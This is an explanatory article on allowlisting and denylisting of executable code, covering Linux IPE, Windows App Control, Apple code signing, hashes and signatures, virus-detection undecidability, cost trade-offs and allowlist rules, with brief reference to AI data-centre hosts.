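# Allowlisting and Denylisting of Code, and Their Use for AI Systems in Data Centres

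## What it means to allow or deny a program

Allowlisting and denylisting are opposite rules for deciding which programs a computer may run. A computer with a denylist runs every program except those on the list, while a computer with an allowlist runs only those on the list. Both rules serve mainly to keep out malware, which is software written to steal data, damage a machine or take control of it, though companies also use them to block unlicensed or outdated software. The choice comes up on phones, office laptops and servers, including the servers that train and run AI models.

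### From a file to running code

A program stored on a disk is a file, and it has no effect until the operating system copies it into memory and points the processor at its first instruction. A check must come before that point to prevent harm, because a later one can only limit the damage.

Linux, the operating system on most servers, is a useful example because anyone can read its code. When a user clicks on a program called "report", a program that is already running, such as the desktop, sends a request called "execve" to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The request includes the name of the file to start. Drysdale (2015), in *Kernel development*, traces what happens next. The kernel opens the file and records which file it is, whose permissions it will run with, and any reasons for caution (for instance, that another program is tracing this one). It reads the first 128 bytes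 of the file, which show the program's format. Before looking for the kernel code that can load that format, it passes the record to a security module, which can block the launch. If the module does so, the request fails before any of the instructions in "report" have run. Otherwise, the kernel prepares the program in memory and starts it.

That checkpoint is a natural place for an *execution gate*, the component that decides, before code starts, whether it may run. Linux includes one, which the kernel documentation describes in *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*. An administrator writes a policy that contains reference values for approved code. IPE compares each file with those values and denies execution if nothing matches. An approved program could still load an unapproved library (a shared file of ready-made code) after it starts, so IPE also runs its check whenever a program tries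 to load a file into memory as executable code.

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes enforcement mode from audit mode, in which allowlisting software only logs what it would have blocked. Administrators use audit mode to find out which legitimate programs a new list would block, but the software offers no protection while it runs in this mode.

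Some measures look like allowlisting but do not check whether a program is approved before it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists several that do not count as allowlisting. They include a company portal from which staff can install approved applications and a web filter that stops them from downloading others. Neither stops a program on a USB stick from running.

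### What happens to a program on no list

Any list, however long, leaves most of the world's software off it. The two rules differ in what the gate does with that remainder.

Sedgewick and colleagues use the term graylist for items that nobody has yet established as either benign or malicious. They describe three ways for a gate to treat such an item: block it, which makes the rule an allowlist; let it run, which makes the rule a denylist; or ask the user or an administrator to decide each time. If a student compiled a harmless program this morning, it is not on any list, so a denylist lets it run, an allowlist blocks it, and a prompting gate asks the user or an administrator. Malware that a criminal compiled this morning is treated the same way under each rule, because the gate has no more information about it than about the student's program. This is why the default matters so much. In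 IPE, the default is one word of the policy, ALLOW or DENY.

The iPhone is probably the most familiar example of allowlisting. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all executable code on the phone must carry a digital signature that traces back to a certificate from Apple. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that the phone checks each page of code as it loads into memory, to catch any change since installation. A user who downloads an unsigned program from a website can't run it, even if it is harmless. In most countries the App Store is the only public source of apps. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* lists Brazil, Japan and the European Union as places where users may also install apps from other marketplaces, but Apple still reviews those apps for malware and other security threats before they reach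 a phone, and the phone still refuses code by default. Like many allowlists, the iPhone's is a rule, in this case about signatures, rather than a literal list of approved apps.

For a denylist, the everyday case is an antivirus scanner. Every Mac comes with one, XProtect, and Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* gives the details. XProtect holds a set of patterns that match known malware. It compares an app with them when the user first launches it, again whenever the app's files change, and again whenever Apple updates the patterns. By default the Mac looks for updates every day. When XProtect finds a match, it blocks the app, moves it to the Trash and alerts the user. An app that matches no pattern passes. (Antivirus makers call these patterns "signatures", which is unfortunate, since they have nothing to do with digital signatures.)

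Few real machines follow a single rule, and a Mac uses a mixture. Its XProtect scanner is a denylist that looks for known malicious patterns, but XProtect also includes an engine that looks for suspicious behaviour. By default, the Mac also requires apps from outside the App Store to have a developer's signature and clearance from Apple, though the user can override this.

Older documents, including the guide by Sedgewick and colleagues, call allowlists and denylists "whitelists" and "blacklists". They also use "application whitelisting" for what the Australian agency prefers to call "application control". Official standards sometimes use the phrase "deny-all, permit-by-exception", which is clumsier but more exact. In 2020 Apple, GitHub and the developers of the Linux kernel announced that they would move away from "whitelist" and "blacklist", but both words remain common.

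### Hashes, signatures and interpreters

A system that enforces an allowlist or denylist must identify files by something other than their names, since anyone can rename a file.

A *hash* is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole content of a file and that in practice changes whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, always gives a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-line note or a film. An example log in the Linux kernel documentation records a switch between two policies whose hashes begin E3B0C442 and 820EEA5B. The first is the SHA-256 hash of empty input, which is the same on every computer. Adding a single comma to an empty file gives an entirely different hash. There are about 10^77 possible values, so nobody expects to find two different files with the same one. A gate can therefore use a match to identify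 a file, wherever it is stored and whatever its name is. However, each update to a program changes its file, so the old hash no longer matches.

A *digital signature* lets a computer check that a particular party approved a file, even if the computer has never seen the file before. The signer creates a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and shares the public key, which can only check them. Suppose a software company releases a new version of its calculator. It computes the file's hash, uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature, and ships the signature with the file. A customer's computer computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If somebody altered the calculator on the way, the hash is different and the test fails. A forger who has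 only the public key can't produce a signature that passes. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* describes how Mac developers sign their software this way, using a private key and a certificate issued by Apple. The certificate is a signed statement of who owns the key, so a machine that trusts Apple can accept developers it hasn't encountered before.

An *interpreter* is a program that carries out instructions it reads as data. Python is one, and so is a command shell, which runs the commands administrators type in a text window. A file that contains the single line print("hello") is plain text, which a processor cannot run directly. The Python interpreter reads the line and puts the word "hello" on the screen. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *execve(2)*, the file to start must be either a binary, meaning code in the processor's own language, or a script whose first line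 names its interpreter. For a script, as Drysdale shows, the kernel starts the interpreter and passes it the script's file name. If the user starts Python first and then gives it the script, the kernel launches only Python. The gate then treats the script as a text file opened by an approved program, and IPE will not check it unless the interpreter requests a check.

### Three meanings of "known to be safe"

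Writers on allowlists often call the listed programs "known good" or "known to be safe". They use these phrases for three different states of knowledge, which need separate names.

A program is *recognised* if it is identical to something seen before, and a matching hash shows only this. One common way to build an allowlist, according to Sedgewick and colleagues, is to record every file on a freshly installed computer. They warn against using a machine that people have already worked on, since any malware there would also go onto the list. The scan would not exclude the malware because it shows only that a file was present on a certain day, not what the file does when it runs.

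A program is *vouched for* if a named party has approved it. App Store approval is of this kind. Apple verifies the real-world identity of each developer, and its reviewers check that apps "generally operate as described" and have no obvious bugs. This provides considerable assurance, since a developer with a known name and address has something to lose, but it still depends on trusting somebody's honesty and competence. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that accepting a publisher's signature means assuming that everything from that publisher deserves trust. A gate that checks only the signature will also admit old versions with known security holes. According to the IPE documentation, the gate offers no defence against a malicious developer who holds a valid signing certificate.

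A program is *shown safe* if there is evidence or proof about what it does. The clearest case would be a mathematical proof that a small program never writes to memory outside its own area. Careful tests give weaker evidence. Either way, the program is shown safe only in some stated respect. Even with the proof about memory, the program might still send its owner's files to a stranger.

A program can be recognised, vouched for or shown to be safe, and one of these does not imply the others. A new release from a familiar company is vouched for, even though no gate has a record of it. An old utility found in a scan of a clean machine is recognised, though perhaps nobody could say who wrote it. A program that someone has shown to be safe still needs a hash or a signature, because a proof about version 4 does not cover version 4.1, and the gate has to identify which version it has been given.

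Some approvals combine allowlisting and denylisting. Before a Mac developer distributes an app outside the App Store, Apple scans it for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a notarization ticket. The Mac then requires this ticket, which works like an allowlist entry. But Apple issues it because the app matched nothing on a denylist, and can revoke it later if the app turns out to be malicious.

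None of these everyday systems shows that a program is safe in any strong sense. *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, a fact sheet from the US National Security Agency, says that every application carries some security risk and that an allowlist limits an organisation to the risks it has chosen to accept.

### An AI data centre

An AI data centre houses computers that train AI models or run them for users. Its basic unit is the host, a server that usually runs Linux and contains a conventional processor and several accelerators. Accelerators are chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), that do most of the calculations. A fast network connects the hosts so that thousands of accelerators can work on one task. The host starts each job and sends its accelerators data and small programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Part of that data is the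 model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training adjusts the weights, while running the model only reads them. Between jobs, they are stored as very large files.

Engineers, researchers and paying customers submit the work, much of it as Python scripts, and a scheduling program assigns it to free machines. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them write and run code or take other actions, also submit work. The IPE documentation recommends IPE for machines with one fixed purpose, such as a network firewall in a data centre. IPE is harder to use on the hosts in an AI data centre, because people send them new programs all day and an agent can write and start one within seconds.

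## The argument for refusing unknown programs

Most new programs are harmless, including those that people and AI agents start in data centres. An allowlist blocks all new programs until somebody approves them. The argument for accepting this dates from 1965, when there was almost no malware, and it was originally about files rather than programs.

### Permission rather than exclusion

By the 1970s many people could use one computer at the same time, and its designers had to stop them from reading or altering each other's files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for this. One of them, which they call fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle nobody can open a file unless a rule permits it, and an allowlist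 applies the same principle to running code.

Their main reason is that nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, and refusing access by default keeps the neglected ones closed. A designer who relies on exclusion has to anticipate every threat, and it is hard to prove that they have.

Proponents also argue that people notice mistakes sooner when a system refuses unknown programs by default. Suppose an administrator mistypes the hash of the payroll program while adding it to an allowlist. The program doesn't start on payday, somebody complains, and the administrator corrects the entry. If the administrator mistypes the hash of some malware while adding it to a denylist, nobody is likely to notice until the malware runs, and it may go unnoticed even after that.

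This argument works for entries missing from a list, but not for entries wrongly added to one. If an administrator puts malware on an allowlist, nobody complains, whereas a wrong denylist entry can cause trouble at once. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) recall in *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* that McAfee's antivirus software once labelled svchost.exe, an important Windows file, as malicious. Saltzer and Schroeder claim only that mistakes tend to fail safely when the default is refusal, and they describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

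### Why no scanner can be exact

A better scanner cannot eliminate unknown programs, and with them the need for a default, because no scanner can correctly determine for every program whether it is harmful. Fred Cohen proved this in the 1980s for one type of malware, the virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

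*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives the proof in a few lines. It begins by assuming that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus". A programmer then writes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which contains a copy of D. When CV starts, it runs D on CV's own code. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program. D is wrong about CV in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so a perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program is a virus undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

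Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result without using CV, which may look like a trick because few people would bother to write it. Evans takes any program P, changes it so that it can't alter any real files, and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. The combined program infects something only if P eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Running P doesn't solve the problem, because a tester who gives up after a million steps can't rule out that P finishes, and the infection begins, one step later.

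Evans adds that similar arguments apply to any interesting behaviour, malicious or not. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

The result also rules out an exact list of safe programs. If a method could tell, for any program, whether it belonged on a list of all programs that never infect others, every program it left off would be a virus. The method would then be a perfect virus detector, which can't exist.

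But an allowlist doesn't have to be exact, because it can keep harmful programs out by also leaving out many harmless ones. An empty list would admit no viruses, but it would be useless. A practical list contains programs that somebody has examined individually. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but a person can still judge a particular program correctly, and for some small programs can even prove the verdict. A denylist also leaves out doubtful programs, but it allows any program it leaves out to run. Any gate that always reaches a decision will sometimes be wrong, and its designer can choose only whether it errs more towards blocking harmless programs or admitting harmful ones.

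Evans warns against overstating the theorem, which assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so a detector could in principle follow a program until it stopped or the machine returned to an earlier state, although this would take an astronomically long time. The theorem also does not rule out scanners that work well on most of the malware they encounter.

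Cohen's other examples are closer to what happens in practice. His sample virus puts the line 1234567 at the start of every file it infects, and a scanner that looks for this line will catch it. An attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456, and the scanner will miss the new version. Cohen also describes a virus that inserts random, pointless statements into each new copy of itself. The copies have different hashes, and he proves that no program can always determine whether two of them are equivalent.

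In 1984 Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. In 1987 he concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, in which nobody accepts information from anyone else, but he thought this unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. He did not conclude that everyone should use allowlists. An allowlist is a compromise, since it admits other people's programs after somebody has approved them. It lacks isolation's guarantee, partly because, as Cohen points out, there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs.

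### What each mistake costs

Since both rules make mistakes, the choice between them depends on how often each mistake happens and how much it costs. Consider a program that is on no list. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful, *H* the cost of running it if it is harmful, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. On average, running the program costs *pH* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The gate should therefore refuse the program when

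*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose, to invent some figures, that a wrongful block costs a company $50 in lost time, and that a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment, costs $500,000. Refusal is then cheaper if more than about one unknown program in 10,000 is harmful. It can make sense to refuse a program that is almost certainly harmless.

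Real gates do better than treating every new program alike, because a denylist blocks some of the harmful ones and an administrator approves many of the harmless ones. In a second invented example, an organisation encounters 1,000,000 new programs, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its denylist catches 98% of the harmful programs and blocks nothing harmless. Its allowlist lets one harmful program through and blocks 5% of the 990,000 harmless ones.

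| | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful programs that run | 200 | 1 |
| Harmless programs blocked | 0 | 49,500 |
| Total cost | 200*H* | *H* + 49,500*B* |

The allowlist is cheaper if 199*H* is greater than 49,500*B*, or when one harmful run costs more than about 249 wrongful blocks. With the earlier figures of $50 and $500,000, a harmful run costs as much as 10,000 wrongful blocks, so the allowlist is much cheaper. If a harmful program only shows unwanted advertisements and takes an hour to remove, the denylist is probably cheaper.

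The answer depends heavily on how many harmless programs the allowlist blocks. If it blocked half of them instead of 5%, as it might where people write new software all day, a harmful run would have to do as much harm as about 2,500 wrongful blocks to justify the allowlist. The example also assumes that every harmful run does the same amount of damage. On a poorly protected network, the first harmful program might reach every machine and do most of the damage. Cutting the number of harmful runs from 200 to 1 would then prevent much less damage than the table suggests.

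A more serious problem is that *p* is not fixed. An attacker can install the same antivirus product as the victim and keep altering a harmful program until the product lets it through. A 98% catch rate on last month's malware is therefore a poor guide to how well the scanner will catch programs that attackers released only after checking that it missed them. If enough attackers do this to lower the catch rate in the example to 50%, the denylist lets 5,000 harmful programs run, and the allowlist becomes the better choice once a harmful run does about ten times as much harm as a wrongful block.

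Testing helps an attacker much less against an allowlist, because each altered version is still not on the list. The attacker has to get a program approved, steal a signing key or misuse a program that the gate already admits, which usually takes more work than changing a few bytes. But if most machines refused unknown programs, more attackers would use these methods. Harmful programs would then make up a smaller share of unknown programs and a larger share of approved ones. The example's figure of one harmful program passing the allowlist might therefore be far too low.

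### Which list is shorter

The best-known attack on denylists is probably *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, an essay by the firewall designer Marcus Ranum. The first idea on his list is "default permit", and the second is "enumerating badness", which means trying to list everything harmful. A typical antivirus product of the time knew of more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his own machine. He thought it absurd to keep track of all those viruses when anyone could keep track of the legitimate applications instead.

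Ranum expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application on them. He replied that a chief technology officer with no idea what the company's technology is doing can't plan for growth or disasters either. This reply is fair but incomplete, because somebody has to know the applications in detail to maintain an allowlist, and Ranum concedes that the officer won't know all of them that well.

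Ranum compares all the malware in the world with the software on one machine. This is reasonable because any of that malware might reach the machine, whereas its owner needs only a few programs. However, he also claims that there are dozens or hundreds of pieces of malware for every legitimate application in the world. The evidence is against that claim, at least if one counts files.

Malware counts did rise far beyond 75,000. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 industry report that nearly one million malicious files were detected per day. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 235 million different samples, not all of them malicious, gathered in one year from VirusTotal, a service that runs users' files through many security tools. Such totals are a poor measure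 of the number of distinct threats, because an attacker can automatically produce new versions of the same malware. In 31% of the 800 malware families that Li and colleagues examined, each file was found on only one machine, and these families accounted for more than 80% of all malware files found on only one machine.

Harmless files are even more numerous. Jonas and colleagues used reports from a Microsoft tool that checked whether a computer could run Windows 7. Between June 2010 and July 2011, 20.7 million machines sent in hashes of their installed programs, covering 36.9 million different files. Half of these files appeared on only one machine. The researchers judged that at least 99.5% of the files were not malware, although the tool mainly recorded programs that users had installed in the normal way, which is rarely how malware arrives. After the first few weeks, each additional machine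 still contributed about 1.6 new files, and this rate barely fell as the number of machines grew from about six million to over 20 million. A US government library of some 20 million known files contained only 0.26% of the files the tool found.

Li and colleagues studied a larger collection, covering billions of program files on 100 million computers over 12 months. The data came from customers of Norton, an antivirus product, who had agreed to share information about their files. The researchers told files apart by their hashes, and they report that 94% were on only one machine. This figure includes files that were on one machine when first scanned but spread later. About 89% of files in 2015 never appeared on a second machine, up from 81% in 2012. A gate has to allow or refuse a file when it first appears, so 94% is the more relevant figure.

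Among these single-machine files, Li and colleagues found 80 harmless ones for every malicious one. This ratio covers only the files they could label with high confidence (16 million harmless and 200,000 malicious), and the rest may differ. If the ratio holds generally, refusing every such file is worthwhile only if running one malicious file does more harm than wrongly blocking 80 harmless ones.

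Much harmless software is unique to one machine. Li and colleagues found that the largest cause was Microsoft's .NET framework, which finishes translating a program into processor code on the user's computer, so the resulting file is different on nearly every machine. Other programs contain a customer's serial number or licence key. Jonas and colleagues found that large companies such as Microsoft and Adobe produced many of the one-off files as well as many of the popular ones. They also compared two versions of Google's Chrome browser released ten days apart. Of the 64 files in each version's folder, 63 had a new hash, although the two versions almost certainly did the same things.

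Ranum's premise fails for the world's files, but it can still hold for the programs on one well-managed machine. Even there, the list is longer than he suggests. The average machine in the Microsoft data had 110 programs and 756 files, not counting shared libraries. An allowlist that identifies each file by its hash would need constant attention, which is one reason to approve whole groups of files, for instance by publisher. The one-off files are also concentrated on relatively few machines. In the Norton data, more than 94% of machines had fewer than 100 of them, and they were especially rare on machines that appeared to have a single purpose or tight central control.

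### When a denylist is the better rule

Under the decision rule, a denylist tends to be the better choice when blocking harmless programs is very disruptive, when running a harmful one does little damage, or when few unknown programs are harmful. A programmer's test machine often meets the first two conditions. The programmer compiles new programs all day, so blocking them would stop the work. If the machine holds nothing valuable and can't reach the rest of the network, a harmful program can do little damage there. Blocking new programs would also disrupt work on hosts where AI agents write and run code, but how much damage a harmful program could do there depends on how well the operator has isolated the hosts.

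Allowlists are harder to apply to home computers. Jonas and colleagues studied whether an automatic allowlist for consumers was feasible and concluded that it would be an "extremely daunting task". Home users install a great variety of software, and there is usually no administrator to approve it. Asking users to decide does not help much, since even security experts find it hard to judge an unfamiliar file. The researchers thought allowlists more promising for companies, many of which already prevented most employees from installing software. They favoured having a security firm supply long lists of known good and known bad files, with the company's own staff deciding about everything else. Apple's App Store shows that consumers can live with an allowlist, but Apple had a new platform and controlled it from the start, whereas Windows already had millions of applications and nobody in charge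 of them.

A better scanner also strengthens the case for a denylist. Li and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to judge single-machine files by features such as their names and the Windows functions they use. It caught 92.1% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If there were 81,000 single-machine files, with 80 harmless files for each malicious one, 1,000 would be malicious. The classifier would block 921 of these and 1,120 harmless files, and would let 79 malicious files run. Refusing all 81,000 would stop those 79 but wrongly block another 78,880 harmless files. This would be worthwhile only if running a malicious file did at least as much harm as about 1,000 wrongful blocks, compared with 80 if there were no classifier.

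That advantage shrinks when attackers adapt. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who could alter a limited share of the features their classifier relied on, and measured how often the classifier would rate a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The score for the final stage of their system fell to 0.92 when attackers controlled 5% of the features, and to 0.88 when they controlled 10%. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers considered this robust, and classifiers that relied on file names alone did considerably worse. But the simulated attackers could alter only a fixed share of the features, and a real attacker with a valuable target can keep trying until a file gets through.

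## How an allowlist recognises a program

An allowlist checks whether a file matches a rule that an administrator has written, regardless of how suspicious the file looks. The rule can refer to the file's location, name, content or publisher, or to the program that installed it. The choice of attribute affects how an attacker might bypass the list and how much work the list requires.

### One launch, step by step

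App Control for Business, Microsoft's main allowlisting system for Windows, is a useful example because Microsoft has published the order in which the system applies its rules. Suppose an accountant double-clicks a payroll program on an office PC.

Before Windows loads the file into memory as code, its kernel passes the file to a component called code integrity, much as Linux consults its security module. Code integrity checks the payroll program only if the organisation's policy covers ordinary programs. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, a policy restricts only code that runs inside the kernel, such as drivers, unless an administrator turns on an option that covers ordinary programs and scripts.

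Code integrity then identifies the file. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the parts that hold the signature and a checksum, so the hash stays the same if the publisher signs the program again. It can also read who signed the file, the name and version number the developer recorded in it, and the folder it is in. Windows looks up some other facts, such as whether the file has a tag showing that a trusted installer put it there.

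Windows then compares these facts with the policy in a fixed order:

1. If a deny rule matches, it blocks the file.
2. If an allow rule matches, it runs the file.
3. If the policy accepts trusted installers and the file has the right tag, it runs the file.
4. If the policy accepts Microsoft's reputation service and the service rates the file as known good, it runs the file.
5. Otherwise, it blocks the file.

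Because deny rules take precedence over allow rules, an administrator can keep a small denylist inside the allowlist. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using one to block certain Microsoft programs that most allowlists approve by default and that attackers can misuse.

If the policy is in enforcement mode and the payroll program matches no allow rule, Windows blocks the program and records the file, its signatures and the process that tried to run it. In audit mode, Windows makes a similar record but lets the program run.

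### What a rule can match

A path rule approves everything in a folder, so anyone who can write to that folder can add a program to the allowlist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011) accepts path rules only if file permissions prevent unauthorised changes. Its sample rules for AppLocker, an older Microsoft system, approve all scripts in the main Windows folder but list 11 exceptions, including subfolders for temporary files and print jobs. App Control reduces this risk by checking, when a program starts, that only administrators can write to its folder.

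On Windows 10, that check treats every MSI file, a common type of installer, as if ordinary users could alter it, which Microsoft lists as a known issue. An administrator who wants to approve these files by path must turn the check off. A loosely written rule is then dangerous. Microsoft's example is a pattern that matches a program in a software deployment folder inside C:\WINDOWS but also one in a "Malware" subfolder of a user's downloads. Path rules need little upkeep, however, because an updated program usually stays in the same folder.

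Name rules are weaker still, and the Australian agency does not consider them suitable. App Control's name rules check the original name stored inside the file rather than the name on the disk, so an employee can't run a blocked game by renaming it "payroll.exe". But an attacker who compiles a program can give it any original name. Attackers can also defeat a file-size check, as Sedgewick and colleagues note, by making a malicious file exactly as long as a harmless one.

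A hash rule is the most exact, but it needs the most upkeep. An administrator who relied on hashes would have needed 63 new entries for the Chrome update that Jonas and colleagues examined. The gate may block the new version until those entries are in place. The administrator also has to remove the hashes of old versions with known security holes, which is easy to forget because leaving them in place doesn't stop anything from working.

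Publisher rules need much less upkeep. Sedgewick and colleagues say that a list of publishers needs updating only when the organisation adds a publisher or an existing one changes its signing key. A rule that names only the publisher also covers programs the organisation doesn't want, so the Australian agency requires the product name as well. App Control can combine the publisher with the file's original name and a minimum version number. The name is useful here because an attacker can't change it without invalidating the signature.

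Publisher rules can't identify unsigned programs, which include many that companies write for their own use. They also can't identify some signed programs. App Control's signature rules, for example, support only RSA signatures, so a program signed only with the newer elliptic-curve methods needs another kind of rule.

The remaining option is to approve whatever a trusted installer puts on the machine. Large organisations often distribute software from a central system, such as Microsoft's Intune, so approving each program again seems redundant. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* explains how App Control avoids this. Windows monitors the trusted installer and any processes it starts, and tags the files they write to disk. App Control later accepts the tag in place of an allow rule.

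This method can approve more files than intended. Some installers open the new program as soon as they finish, and Windows then also tags the files that the program creates during its first run. An attacker with administrator rights may be able to bypass the system entirely. The method can also miss legitimate files. When a program updates itself, the new files have no tag, and Microsoft says that Intune tags only programs deployed after the organisation turns the feature on.

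App Control's reputation option is more controversial. The Australian agency says that checking a program's reputation with a cloud service before running it is not application control, presumably because the decision depends on an outside service's rating rather than on the organisation's approval. CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency response team, is less strict and says that many organisations can achieve the intent of application control with modern security software that detects and blocks malicious activity. However, such software allows unknown programs unless it detects something suspicious about them.

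A hash rule identifies a specific file, and a publisher rule relies on the publisher's signature. A path or installer rule shows only that the file is in a folder the administrator trusts or was put there by a trusted installer.

### What happens when a program is updated

Suppose version 4.0 of the payroll program has a security hole, which its publisher fixes in version 4.1. The publisher signs both versions, and both have the same original name and go in the same folder. The organisation wants version 4.1 to run and version 4.0 to stop running.

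| Rule in place before the update | Does 4.1 run? | Can a copy of 4.0 still run? |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Yes | Yes, if it is in the approved folder |
| Original name | Yes | Yes, from any folder |
| Hash of 4.0 | No, until an administrator adds the new hash | Yes, until an administrator removes the old hash |
| Publisher and product name | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher, original name and minimum version 4.0 | Yes | Yes, until an administrator raises the minimum to 4.1 |
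| Trusted installer | Yes, if the trusted installer delivers it | Yes, if the copy still has its tag |

The hash rule is the strictest, but it gives the worst result if nobody updates it, because it blocks the fixed version and allows the vulnerable one. The rule with a minimum version is probably the best choice here, because the update works at once and the administrator can later exclude version 4.0 by changing one number. App Control can also block every version up to a certain number with a deny rule, which would work alongside any of the allow rules in the table.

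The results differ if an attacker adds malware to version 4.1. The hash rule blocks the altered file because the hash has changed, and both publisher rules block it because the signature no longer matches. The name rule lets it run, and so does the path rule if the attacker can get it into the approved folder. The installer rule blocks it unless the trusted installer delivered it.

If the payroll program downloads version 4.1 itself, the trusted-installer rule may block the update. Microsoft says an administrator can sometimes designate the program's own updater as a trusted installer, but should review it first. The gate would then accept whatever that updater writes, so an attacker who took control of the updater could install other programs.

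Administrators can combine rules to avoid many of these problems. Microsoft describes a department whose servers run signed software from a few suppliers and one unsigned in-house program that rarely changes. The administrator approves the signed software by publisher and the in-house program by hash. Suppliers' updates then run without a policy change, and only a new version of the in-house program requires one.

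### From Tripwire to App Control

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released Tripwire, an ancestor of these systems, at Purdue University in 1992 to help administrators of Unix machines find out whether an intruder had altered important files. Tripwire recorded the files' hashes and other properties in a database, later compared the files with these records, and reported any differences. It could not block anything, so an intruder's program could run and do its damage before anyone saw the report. Such checkers are still in use, and Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting products can also monitor files for changes.

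In 2001, Microsoft included Software Restriction Policies in Windows XP, which let an administrator block programs by default and make exceptions by path, hash or certificate. Microsoft later listed the feature as deprecated, meaning that it was no longer being developed and might be removed. BornCity's *Windows 11 22H2 no longer supports Software Restriction Policies (SRP)* (2022) reported that the feature had stopped working in that version of Windows. A routine upgrade could therefore have left an organisation that still relied on it without a block on unapproved programs.

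AppLocker, which arrived with Windows 7 in 2009, made allowlists easier to introduce. Microsoft's *AppLocker Overview* lists an audit-only mode and automatic rule generation among the improvements over Software Restriction Policies. AppLocker can also apply different rules to different people on a shared computer. Microsoft still issues security fixes for AppLocker but no longer adds features, and it states in *AppLocker* that the product is not a "defensible Windows security feature". Microsoft recommends App Control to organisations that need robust protection against an attacker.

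App Control came with Windows 10 in 2015 and has had several names, including Device Guard and Windows Defender Application Control. Its policies apply to the whole machine and all its users. The Australian agency notes that App Control can use virtualisation, which isolates part of a computer's software from the rest, to stop an attacker with administrator rights from disabling it. In 2026 it was still Microsoft's main allowlisting product for organisations, and administrators could manage it through Intune.

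Microsoft offers home users Smart App Control, which it says allows a program to run only if an AI system predicts that the program is safe. This avoids the need for an administrator, one of the main obstacles Jonas and colleagues saw to allowlisting on home computers. But the prediction can be wrong, and Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* says that users cannot make an exception for a single program. They can instead turn the whole feature off or ask the developer to sign the program. Recent updates let users turn the feature back on without reinstalling Windows.

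On Macs, organisations can use Santa, which Google released as open-source software in the mid-2010s. In monitor mode, Santa blocks only programs on a denylist, and in lockdown mode it allows only approved ones. Its rules can identify a program by its hash or by details of its signature, such as the developer's Apple team number. Google stopped maintaining Santa in 2025, and a company called North Pole Security took over development with its own version.

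In 2009 the Linux kernel gained the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as the machine uses them and keeps a log that another computer can check. The log showed what a server had run, but IMA could not yet prevent anything from running. Since 2012, IMA has also been able to compare a file with a stored hash or signature and refuse access if they don't match.

IPE, the Linux gate described earlier, has been part of the kernel since 2024. It can approve a whole read-only disk image by a single hash, which suits machines that operators update by replacing the image instead of changing individual files. Administrators who update programs individually can use fapolicyd, a separate Linux tool that can approve files by path or hash. It can also accept whatever the system's package manager has installed and recorded, much as App Control accepts programs from a trusted installer.

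### How an organisation introduces an allowlist

Enforcing an allowlist immediately is likely to block something important on the first day. The official guidance therefore recommends introducing it gradually, starting by deciding what to approve.

Scanning a clean machine is a quick way to inventory its programs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) considers it more secure to approve programs according to business requirements than to approve whatever is already installed. Establishing those requirements takes longer, because somebody has to ask each department what it uses and why. The agency also prefers organisations to write their own rules instead of relying on a vendor's.

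A log-only period follows. Microsoft's *Plan for App Control for Business lifecycle policy management* describes a loop in which administrators deploy the policy in audit mode, examine the programs it would have blocked, correct the rules and repeat until few unexpected blocks remain. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend including software updates in these tests, and suggest that an allowlisting product may be unsuitable if administrators have to turn it off to install security fixes.

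Audit mode can't reveal everything. A program that accountants use once a year won't appear in a month of logs. Microsoft also warns that some applications behave differently even in audit mode, and that App Control's restrictions on dynamically loaded .NET code have no audit mode.

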